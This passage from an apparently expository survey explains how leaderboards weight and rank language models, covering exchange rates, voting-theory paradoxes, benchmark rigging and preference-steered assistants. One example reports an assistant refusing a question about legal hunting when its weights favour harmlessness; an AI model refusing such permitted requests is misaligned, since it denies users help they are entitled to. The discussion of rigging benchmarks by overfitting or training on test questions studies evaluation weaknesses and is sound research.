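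The exchange rates depend on which models are on the board, so adding a model changes every model's score. T5 has a large effect because its accuracy is so close to RoBERTa's that dividing by the difference gives huge ratios. Without T5, a point of accuracy would be worth only 0.68 GB or 0.69 examples per second, and speed and memory would count for much more. With weights of one third each, FastText would rank first, the majority baseline second and DeBERTa fifth out of six. Adding T5 puts DeBERTa first, even though neither DeBERTa nor FastText has changed. By Arrow's theorem, using rank-based scores would not in general remove this kind of dependence. The ranking is more stable under the default weights, which keep the other six models in the same order with or without T5.

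The *z-score*, a more common way to put scores on one scale, subtracts the average over all models and divides by the standard deviation. Ma and colleagues found that it worked worse because one extreme value can dominate. T5's memory use is as unusual as the majority baseline's poor accuracy, so the two count about equally. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the weighted average of z-scores was −0.07 for T5 and 0.10 for the baseline, even though T5 was right about twice as often. On hate speech, the baseline scored higher than even DeBERTa, 0.24 to 0.23.

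Z-scores also depend on the set of models, so they share the Dynascore's instability. The Dynascore has a further problem: it ranks the majority baseline above FastText on reviews, although the baseline is 17 points less accurate. The baseline always gives the same answer, even when a name in the input changes, so it gets 100 for fairness and robustness. Changing the exchange rate can't fix these measures, because they reward a program for ignoring its input.

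Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, used the Dynascore to rank search systems on accuracy, cost and response time. On a test of web queries, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the medium setting of ColBERTv2 beat the small setting by 19.127 to 19.118. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the small setting won. Paying for a graphics processor became worthwhile when cost had a weight of 0.01. Another system, BT-SPLADE-L, generally won when cost and speed mattered much more than accuracy. The large setting of ColBERTv2 never won on this test, since it was slower and more expensive than the medium setting and no more accurate. On a second test, with questions translated from several languages, the large setting won for most weights.

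Dynabench, the platform that hosted Dynaboard, no longer belongs to Facebook. A notice on Facebook Research's *dynabench* page directs visitors to MLCommons, the association behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, in use since November 2026. Nine evaluations fall into four categories, each with a quarter of the weight:

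| Category | Evaluation | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | computing tasks in a terminal | 10% |
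| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not hallucinating |
| | HLE-Diamond | very hard expert questions | 10% |

The index is a weighted sum, so the exchange rates between evaluations are the same for every model. Most evaluations produce a percentage. Five percentage points on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 15%, add 0.75 index points. The same gain requires 7.5 percentage points on an evaluation with a weight of 10%, or 15 on one with a weight of 5%.

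Briefcase produces an *Elo rating*, a number originally used for chess players, which the testers calculate from comparisons between pairs of models. It enters the index as (Elo − 500)/2000, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1, so gains beyond a rating of 2,500 add nothing. Between those limits, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 100/2000 × 15 = 0.75 index points, as much as five percentage points on FrontierCode. Halving the divisor of 2,000 would double the value of each Elo point, just as doubling the 15% weight would.

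The number of questions in each benchmark also creates exchange rates between questions. CritPt has 40 problems, so solving one more every time adds 0.25 index points, as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000. Artificial Analysis removed 30 easier physics problems that seven leading models had always solved; if it had kept them, each problem would have been worth 0.14 points. Removing them changed what the 10% weight means, because it now covers a different range.

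Some of the scores in the sum are far from linear, so a small improvement in the quality of a model's answers can raise the index a lot. A model scores zero on an AutomationBench task if it breaks a rule, however much of the work it completes, and zero on a FrontierCode task if it fails any essential check. GDP.pdf counts only answers that meet every criterion, and its tasks average about 13 criteria. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.90, it would pass about 26% of the tasks, and at 0.95 it would pass about 52%.

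The hallucination component shows how much the weights can matter for one model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead on Briefcase and 9 percentage points ahead on AutomationBench. Its hallucination rate (roughly, how often it answers wrongly when it should decline) was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. At today's weights, these differences would be worth 0.68, 0.45 and 2.05 index points respectively. Hallucination would contribute the most, despite its weight of only 5%, because the improvement was so large. A model that declined every factual question would also get the full 5 points.

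Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, so that old scores stay stable. Adding a new model therefore can't change the exchange rates, as it could on Dynaboard, but a new version of the index can. The category for agents, now called Knowledge Work, had a weight of 25% in January 2026, 34% in June and 25% again from October, when the company also replaced several evaluations. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Three days later, under a revised index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 4 points above Sol. Astra's score is now 57 on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. The two scores come from different utility functions, so the lower one doesn't mean that Astra got worse.

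### Different weights for different professions

The company also publishes six indexes for particular kinds of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in a profession's real tasks. Four of the six reward models for not hallucinating:

| Component | Legal | Strategy & Ops | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
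| Knowledge of the field | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Not hallucinating | 15% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Long office projects (Briefcase) | 25% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Workflows across apps | 5% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Reasoning | 15% | – | 15% | 10% |
| Long documents or records | 10% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

In the legal index, a percentage point less hallucination is worth half a point of knowledge, compared with a fifth of a point in the strategy and operations index. Suppose model A scores 60 for knowledge and 30 for not hallucinating, model B scores 50 and 60, and they are equal on everything else. Model B leads by 1.5 points in the legal index but trails by 1 point in strategy and operations. Model A would also win in the engineering and economics indexes, where hallucination has no weight.

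Frequency is a questionable basis for these weights because counting tasks leaves out how much harm each failure does. Lawyers look up statutes more often than they encounter an invented court case, but one invented case in a filing may do more damage than many gaps in knowledge. The problem is clear in the engineering index, where an invented material strength could be dangerous even if it rarely occurs.

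Changing the preference vector did not always change which model ranked first. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 led all six indexes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The choice of index mattered more among models with downloadable weights. GLM-5.2 was the best of these in five indexes, but DeepSeek V4 Pro led the strategy and operations index with a score of 38.

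### How far the weights can move

A reader who doubts the weights can calculate how much they would have to change to reverse a ranking. For a weighted sum, this takes only the difference between two models in each category. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, gives category scores for Mistral Large 4 under version 5.0. The rival in this table is imaginary:

| | Knowledge Work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights |
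|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 26.05 |
| Imaginary rival | 32.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 26.50 |
| Difference | 8.6 | −9.1 | −5.0 | 3.7 | −0.45 |

Moving one percentage point of weight from Coding to Knowledge Work reduces the 0.45-point deficit of Mistral's model by (8.6 + 9.1)/100 = 0.177 points, so the models tie after a shift of about 2.5 percentage points. If the extra weight comes equally from the other three categories instead, the models tie when Knowledge Work has a weight of 28.7%.

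Artificial Analysis itself made larger changes than these during 2026. With the June weights of 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and science, and 18% for general ability, Mistral's model would lead by 27.2 to 27.0. An operator could therefore reverse the order of two such models by changing only the weights, while keeping them reasonable.

Raschka warns that category scores do not reproduce the official total exactly, partly because the total uses a frozen Briefcase rating while the published rating can change. The total also depends on chance, because six of the nine evaluations have 132 tasks or fewer. Five of these six, all but Briefcase, are scored as percentages. If a model succeeds about half the time and the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the choice of tasks in those five alone gives the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. The error in a comparison is usually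 smaller because both models are tested on the same tasks, but a lead of 0.45 points would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

When one model has a clear lead, the same calculation can show that the weights hardly affect the ranking. If one model leads another in all four categories, it dominates the other, and no choice of category weights can reverse their order. Publishing the range of weights over which each model leads would give readers more information than a single list, and it would require no extra testing.

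### An index without a preference vector

The Epoch Capabilities Index answers a different question. Epoch AI, a research group, calls it an aggregate measure of capability, and uses it to compare models over several years. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023, longer than any model since. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) explain that the method behind the index estimates three things from a large and incomplete table of results: each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In such a model,

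expected score = f(a × (ability − difficulty)),

where f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a is the sharpness. The ability estimates are the numbers that best account for all the scores together.

With the logistic curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a = 1 and two benchmarks of difficulty 0 and 4, a model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. With an ability of 3, it should score 95% and 27%. A gain of 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark is therefore evidence of the same progress as a gain of 15 on the hard one. This common scale makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, even if the old benchmarks have become too easy for new models.

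In these calculations, a benchmark's influence on the result depends on how well it predicts the other scores, not on anyone's priorities. A user who cares only about coding has no parameter to adjust. The method also assumes that the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark. It gives each model only one number, so it can't represent assistants A (90, 40) and C (35, 90) as different kinds of assistant.

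The choice of benchmarks still affects the rankings. Lin and Lin tested this with 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, using a related method that fits one curve per benchmark. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, which provide no new information, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. This correction could backfire when developers reported different subsets of a group of similar benchmarks, but calculating the weights separately for each model fixed the problem. The weights are meant to avoid counting the same evidence twice, not to express anyone's preferences.

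### The cost of letting users choose

Leaderboards with adjustable weights serve more people, but they may be easier to overfit. Developers see their scores, change their models and submit again. After many rounds, a model may lead because it suits the particular test questions. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully prevent this, since developers can learn something about them from every published score.

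*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that leaderboards lose some protection when there are many possible rankings. That protection was thought to come from developers responding mainly to clear new records, which are rare and so reveal little. In the paper's example, three models have error rates on two criteria of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). At equal weights, the second model improves on the first, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5, and the third sets no record. But the third is the best so far for a user who cares only about the second criterion, so a leaderboard that serves all users must reveal its success as well.

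Their theorem concerns how many test questions a leaderboard needs to estimate the best score so far, to a fixed accuracy, under any weights that users request. Let k be the number of submissions and d the number of criteria. If d is fixed, the required number of questions grows like log k. If d is at least a certain constant times log k, the required number grows like √k in the worst case. An increase from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The √k growth remains even if the leaderboard reveals only the name of an approximately best model.

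Allouah and Duchi also attacked recorded results from four real benchmarks. Their attacker chose two existing language models and submitted thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to decide which of the two models answered each question. The attacker then kept the rules that looked successful and combined them by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records on the overall score. In the other, it revealed the separate task scores of any router that no earlier submission dominated.

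The final router never came first on fresh questions. On the reused questions, it came first in 48.5% of trials with overall records and 95.2% of trials with task scores. On one benchmark, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes such errors.

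One proposal is to release a result only if it beats all earlier ones by a clear margin under some weighting, with random noise added, but a large margin hides real improvements. Limiting the choice of weights also helps. If users may rank models only on one criterion at a time, the √k penalty appears only once the number of criteria grows in proportion to k, rather than log k. Artificial Analysis limits the choice by offering a few fixed indexes, but it also publishes results for the separate evaluations, which anyone can combine using other weights.

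## HELM and rankings built only from the order on each metric

The designers of Dynaboard and Artificial Analysis had to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. Designers can avoid this decision by using only the order of the models on each metric. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford University project that began in 2022, took this approach for its first few years. Its software has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

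HELM's scores were hard to add up because they measured different things. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) describe a version with nine kinds of task. The score on a medical exam is the share of correct answers, while the score for a translation measures how much of its wording matches a reference translation. They call averaging such numbers "dubious semantically". Using only the order of the models on each task avoids this problem because the order doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Squaring the safety scores of assistants A, B and C changed which had the highest weighted sum, but it cannot change a ranking built only from their order on each metric.

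### Mean win rate and the Borda count

HELM Lite ranks models by *mean win rate*. On each task, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the leaderboard averages these shares over all tasks. The *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives n − 1 points to the best of n models on a task, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last, and adds up each model's points over all tasks. Without ties, a model's points on a task equal the number of models it beats, so the two rules always produce the same ranking.

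A (90, 40), B (62, 62) and C (35, 90) each get 2 Borda points in total, so they tie. Adding assistant D (60, 35), which both A and B dominate, breaks the tie. D beats C on helpfulness and loses every other comparison, so A and B now have 4 points each, C has 3 and D has 1. C falls behind A and B even though the scores of all three are unchanged. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage of mean win rate, and the Dynascore shares it.

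Mean win rate also sets an exchange rate between metrics, because overtaking one model on helpfulness raises it as much as overtaking one on safety. A small improvement therefore counts for a lot on a metric where many models have similar scores, and for nothing where the next model is far ahead.

### A cycle and a reversal

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied such rankings on HELM MMLU, which tests 23 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models date from early 2024 or earlier, so the results are useful for judging the ranking methods but not for choosing a model today.

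One simple method is majority voting, with each metric as one vote. A model beats another if it does better on more of the metrics. These are the results of three models in Formal Logic, where shorter times and shorter answers count as better:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

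GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, and Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, which completes a cycle, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all three pairwise results. Mean win rate avoids the cycle only by giving a three-way tie, since each model is first on one metric, second on another and last on the third.

The table also shows how much information a ranking loses when it uses only the order on each metric. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, even though its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower.

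In High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on the same three metrics, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus fell one place on time and GPT-3.5 kept its place. The average ranks were so close that this change dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

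Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects, and reversals among the top 15 models in 44. The cycle count needs some care because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count, and the search covered up to about 30,000 combinations per subject. Each combination was a set of three metrics from a list of six and a set of three models with complete results. In a separate test with accuracy, time and length, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%. Each case was one of 83 sets of three to nine models in one subject.

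### Arrow's theorem

Better voting rules cannot solve these problems completely. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three models and two metrics, no rule that uses only the orders can meet all of the following conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of orders on the metrics. |
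| Social ordering | The result is a complete and transitive ranking of the models. |
| Weak Pareto | A model that does better than another on every metric ranks above it. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each metric, not on where other models stand. |
| Non-dictatorship | No metric always determines the overall order, whatever the others show. |

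To see how the conditions conflict in a special case, suppose there are three metrics and the rule treats all metrics alike and all models alike. Independence then requires it to treat every two-to-one split the same way, whether by following the majority, following the minority or declaring a tie. In Formal Logic, the metrics split two to one on all three pairs of models. Following the majority gives a cycle, and following the minority reverses it.

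Declaring a tie fails for another set of orders. Suppose three metrics rank the models X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; and X, Z, Y. The metrics split two to one between X and Y and between Y and Z, so both pairs tie. Transitivity requires X and Z to tie as well. But X is better than Z on every metric, so weak Pareto requires X to rank higher. Arrow's theorem extends the conclusion to rules that treat metrics or models unequally.

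Majority voting violates social ordering, because it can produce cycles. Ranking models by accuracy alone meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

Mean win rate violates independence. This condition concerns the positions of models already on the leaderboard, but the Llama-2 example can be put in that form. If Llama-2 were last on every metric, each other model would gain one win per metric, so their overall order would be the same as without Llama-2. Moving Llama-2 up to its actual positions then reverses the overall order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, although their order on each metric stays the same.

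### Keeping the sizes of the scores

The theorem covers only rules that ignore the sizes of the scores. A utility function with exchange rates is one way to avoid it, because it uses the sizes and makes them comparable. It calculates a number for each model from that model's own scores, and ranking models by a number cannot create a cycle. Adding a model also can't reverse the order of two existing ones, provided that the designer sets the exchange rates without reference to the models on the leaderboard.

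Suppose a user comparing the three models in Formal Logic gives no weight to bytes. GPT-4 is 16 percentage points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and 0.17 seconds slower, so it ranks first under a weighted sum unless a second is worth more than 16/0.17, or about 94 percentage points of accuracy. To rank GPT-4 first, the user only needs to know that their exchange rate is below 94 points per second.

Majority voting gives a designer much less control. The designer can give accuracy more influence by counting its order several times, as Gordienko and colleagues suggest, but with three metrics this allows few distinct rankings. If accuracy has more than half of the votes, it alone determines the ranking. If every metric has less than half, any two that agree outvote the third, as they do with equal weights.

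### Orders that fit along a line

The other option is to give up universal domain. Real metrics don't produce every possible combination of orders, and some combinations never lead to cycles. The best-known are *single-peaked* orders, where the models can be arranged along a line so that, on every metric, rankings fall as one moves away from that metric's top model in either direction. For example, if the line runs from small models to large ones, speed may peak at the small end and accuracy near the large end.

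With three models, this simply means that at least one model is not last on any metric. The Formal Logic results fail the test, because each model is last once. The results for Human Aging pass it:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

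Each metric has a different winner, but the June version of GPT-4 is never last, so it can be placed in the middle of the line. It beats each of the other two models on two metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats the November version of GPT-4 on time and length. The resulting ranking has no cycle, with the June version first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version third.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking if the orders are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd. If the metrics are listed by the position of their top models on the line, the middle metric's top model beats any model to its left, because it ranks higher on that metric and every later one, and these metrics form a majority. The same argument works for models to its right. Removing the winner and repeating the process gives the rest of the ranking. Majority voting then meets all of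 Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

A ranking can be consistent without being sensible. In Human Aging the middle metric is length, and the June version of GPT-4 gives shorter answers than GPT-3.5 by an average of 0.013 bytes, or three bytes in total over the subject's 223 questions. If GPT-3.5's answers had been the slightly shorter ones, it would have ranked first despite being 7 percentage points less accurate.

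A consistent ranking can still serve a large minority of users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with users' votes in place of metrics. In it, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. These orders are single-peaked and the majority ranking runs from a to f, so the top three are the three models the minority likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population with the same head-to-head percentages, in which every user's favourite is among the top three. A leaderboard that uses only head-to-head results can't distinguish the two populations.

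### How often the orders have this structure

Gordienko and colleagues combined their 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the orders were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They also tested for two other structures that prevent cycles when the number of metrics is odd: a hierarchy of groups that all metrics separate in the same way, and near-agreement among all metrics. At least one of the three structures was present in all subjects in 1,620 settings.

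The 41% mostly reflects metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six available metrics were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly an answer's format must match. Of the 415 settings with only these metrics, 411 were single-peaked in all subjects. Of the 3,071 settings that included running time or length, 1,015 (33%) were. Single-peakedness is therefore most common where it is least useful to a leaderboard, because metrics that nearly agree give much the same ranking under any reasonable rule.

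Still, with nine models and three metrics, 23% of the individual subjects were single-peaked, compared with 0.004% for random orders, so the structure is not just chance. The count for whole settings also depends on how ties are broken. Breaking them alphabetically gave the 1,426 settings and reverse alphabetically gave 1,342, but only 1,208 passed under both.

On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, the metrics were accuracy and two computing times, and the orders were never single-peaked. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40 of these datasets, which is possible because single-peakedness guarantees a consistent ranking but is not required for one. On another 21, one model beat every other, although there was a cycle among the models below it. When no model beats every other, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest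 group whose members all beat every model outside it. The designer can then choose within the group according to their priorities, for instance by taking the most accurate model.

A leaderboard can also avoid some conflicts between metrics by leaving some of them out of the combined ranking. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) ranks 66 engineering models by head-to-head wins, with less weight on correlated metrics, but reports computing time separately. Users must then decide how much extra computing time a better model is worth.

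### Training on the test to reach first place

Developers have commercial reasons to raise their models' leaderboard rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A cruder way to raise a score is to train the model on the test questions.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training brings a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else, which favours the cheat. They did this for each of 22 models on HELM MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Each task now has one vote, as each metric did before. The median numbers of tasks were:

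| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority voting | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An imaginary leaderboard with 101 models and ten tasks shows why mean win rate is much harder to manipulate than mean score. The leader scores 60 on every task and beats all 100 other models, while a cheater's model scores 40 and beats 50. Under mean score, the cheater's model is 200 points behind in total and gains 60 points from each perfect score, so training on four tasks is enough. Under mean win rate, it is 500 wins behind. Each perfect score adds 50 wins and takes one from the leader, so the cheater has to train on all ten tasks.

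Stronger models need fewer subjects to overtake the leader. Among the quarter of MMLU models with the highest mean scores, the median number needed was 6.5 under the mean score and 21 under mean win rate. With five subjects or fewer, two models could overtake the leader under the mean score, but none could under mean win rate.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This offers little protection against cheating in practice, because they found the exact minimum for all of these models on a laptop, and the whole analysis took at most two hours. A cheat could also settle for a slightly larger set.

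The calculation covers only training. Another weakness of mean win rate is that the builder of assistant A could push C into third place by entering D, without improving A. Entering extra models can't change the order of the existing models in a ranking by mean score.

HELM's Capabilities leaderboard switched from mean win rate to mean scores in 2025, because mean win rate depends on the set of models and reacts strongly to small differences in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores, with 0.786 for the best model with downloadable weights. Adding models later won't change that score, but averaging brings back exchange rates between tests, since a simple average treats a point on any one test as equal to a point on any other.

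## Language assistants steered by a preference vector

A developer can train one language assistant to take a preference vector as input and adapt its answers to it. Users can then change the weights themselves, whereas a user who disagrees with a leaderboard's weights can only pick another finished model. Researchers often score such an assistant for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so a user might set the weights to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a homework question and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for a birthday speech. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability, and contrasts it with standard training, which commits a model to one average preference that the developer chose.

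### From comparisons to a combined reward

The developer first needs a score for each objective. People see two answers to the same question and pick the more helpful one. From many such choices, the developer fits a *reward model*, a neural network that gives answer y to question x a number r(x, y). The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

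An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Comparisons about harm and humour give two more reward models. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies on any scale.

The three scores go into a weighted sum, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise its average. Developers also subtract a penalty, β times a measure of how far the assistant's answers have drifted from the original model's. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a convenient property of this set-up. If πᵢ is the best policy for objective i alone, the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

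π₁(y | x)^(w₁) × π₂(y | x)^(w₂) × π₃(y | x)^(w₃).

This works because the best policy for a reward r multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), so adding rewards multiplies probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers. The purely helpful policy gives the first a probability of 0.8, and the purely harmless policy gives it 0.1. With equal weights, the combined policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.40, and a helpfulness weight of 0.7 raises this to 0.58.

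### One model for many vectors

The oldest approach, MORLHF, trains a separate model for every preference vector. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), covering eleven vectors over helpfulness and harmlessness this way took 102 GPU hours. Later methods reduce the computation by merging models, guiding the model's choice of words, or giving the model the vector as an input.

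Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one expert model per objective and merges the experts by averaging their parameters, weighted by the preference vector. This took 18.5 GPU hours. The average of two networks is not guaranteed to behave like a compromise between them.

Multi-Objective Decoding, or MOD (2024), keeps the experts separate and applies the product formula to each *token*, a word or part of a word. The formula is exact for whole answers but only approximate when applied token by token, and every expert has to run at every step. GenARM (2024) leaves the assistant unchanged and adds weighted scores, which small reward models compute one token at a time. PARM (2025) replaces these models with a single reward model that takes the preference vector as an input.

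Other methods condition the assistant itself on the user's priorities. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts target scores in the prompt, so the developer has to know which scores are achievable. Panacea (2024) builds the preference vector into the network's layers. MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, begins the prompt with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it samples a preference vector, writes it into the prompt and uses it to weight the rewards for the answer. Training took 9 GPU hours.

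LambdaMix combines conditioning with merging. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, add a small set of parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. The preference vector sets how much of each adapter goes into the model. Unlike Rewarded Soups with its experts, LambdaMix trains the adapters together under many mixtures, so training directly improves the compromises between objectives.

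In LambdaMix, the same weights can set different exchange rates between objectives on different questions. For each question, LambdaMix generates a group of answers and rescales their scores on each objective to have a standard deviation of 1 before weighting them. If the answers to one question vary four times as much in helpfulness as in harmlessness, equal weights make a point of harmlessness worth four points of helpfulness. On another question, the reverse may be true. The rescaling improved results on helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models tested.

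### What a changed vector should change

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO lists nine kinds of animal and praises hunting. With equal weights, it gives a shorter list and adds advice on licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. The refusal follows the preference vector, which gives helpfulness no weight, but few people asking about a legal hobby would want it.

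Measuring this over many questions requires more than one number. Suppose an assistant behaves like A (90, 40) when all the weight is on helpfulness and like C (35, 90) when it is all on safety. Swapping the two behaviours would give users the opposite of what they asked for but leave the hypervolume unchanged. The *mean inner product*, which averages w·v over the tested vectors, would fall from 90 to 37.5. However, it measures users' utility, not responsiveness, so an assistant that ignored the vector and always scored (92, 92) would get 92.

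Karouzos and Aletras therefore also report two direct measures. The *span* is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score across the tested vectors. A *reversal* occurs when an objective's average score falls when its weight rises.

With two objectives, an assistant that truly maximised the weighted sum would have no reversals, meaning that raising the weight on one objective would never lower its score. Let v be the assistant's value vector at weights w, and v′ its value vector at weights w′. Then w·v ≥ w·v′ and w′·v′ ≥ w′·v, and adding these gives (w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0. If w′ gives more weight to helpfulness, the change in helpfulness must be at least as high as the change in harmlessness. If helpfulness fell, harmlessness would therefore fall too, and v would score higher than v′ at w′, which contradicts w′·v′ ≥ w′·v. In practice, the drift penalty and random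 variation between answers can still produce small reversals.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B with eleven vectors:

| | LambdaMix | Vector in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |
| Span, helpfulness | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Span, harmlessness | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Reversals, helpfulness | 1 | 3 |
| Reversals, harmlessness | 0 | 2 |

The model with the vector in its prompt barely responded to it, but MAESTRO, which uses the same kind of prompt, beat the other single-model methods in its own tests. The two studies used different base models and training algorithms, and neither tested the other's method, so it is unclear which approach steers better. Models seem to need training to follow weights at all. *MATO* (2026) reports that putting weights in an untrained model's prompt gave good scores but poor steering, and Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO covered four to five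 times the range of its untrained base model.

### The common-agency study

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes CAGE, a way to guide decoding that does not simply add up the weighted scores. In economics, *common agency* means that several parties pay the same agent to act in their interests. In CAGE, the parties are the objectives and the agent is the language model.

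At each step, CAGE takes the model's 50 most likely next tokens. A reward model for objective j gives each token a score qⱼ, and the objective's payment for that token, yⱼ, can be anywhere from 0 to wⱼqⱼ. CAGE multiplies the token's original probability by e^(Y/τ), where Y is the total payment for that token and τ = 0.1, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The payoff to objective j is the average of wⱼqⱼ − yⱼ under these new probabilities. A higher payment makes a token more likely but reduces the objective's gain from it. An algorithm finds each objective's best payments given the others' and repeats this until the payments stop changing. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities are unique.

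One test question is whether to swim in a lake despite a "no swimming" sign. Suppose "Yes" and "No" start out equally likely, and the weighted scores are 0.6 for "Yes" from helpfulness and 0.3 for "No" from harmlessness. Adding the full scores would raise the probability of "Yes" to 95%. In the game, the offers are 0.25 for "Yes" and 0.16 for "No", which gives "Yes" a probability of 71%. A preference vector therefore has a milder effect under CAGE than under simple addition, even with the same reward models.

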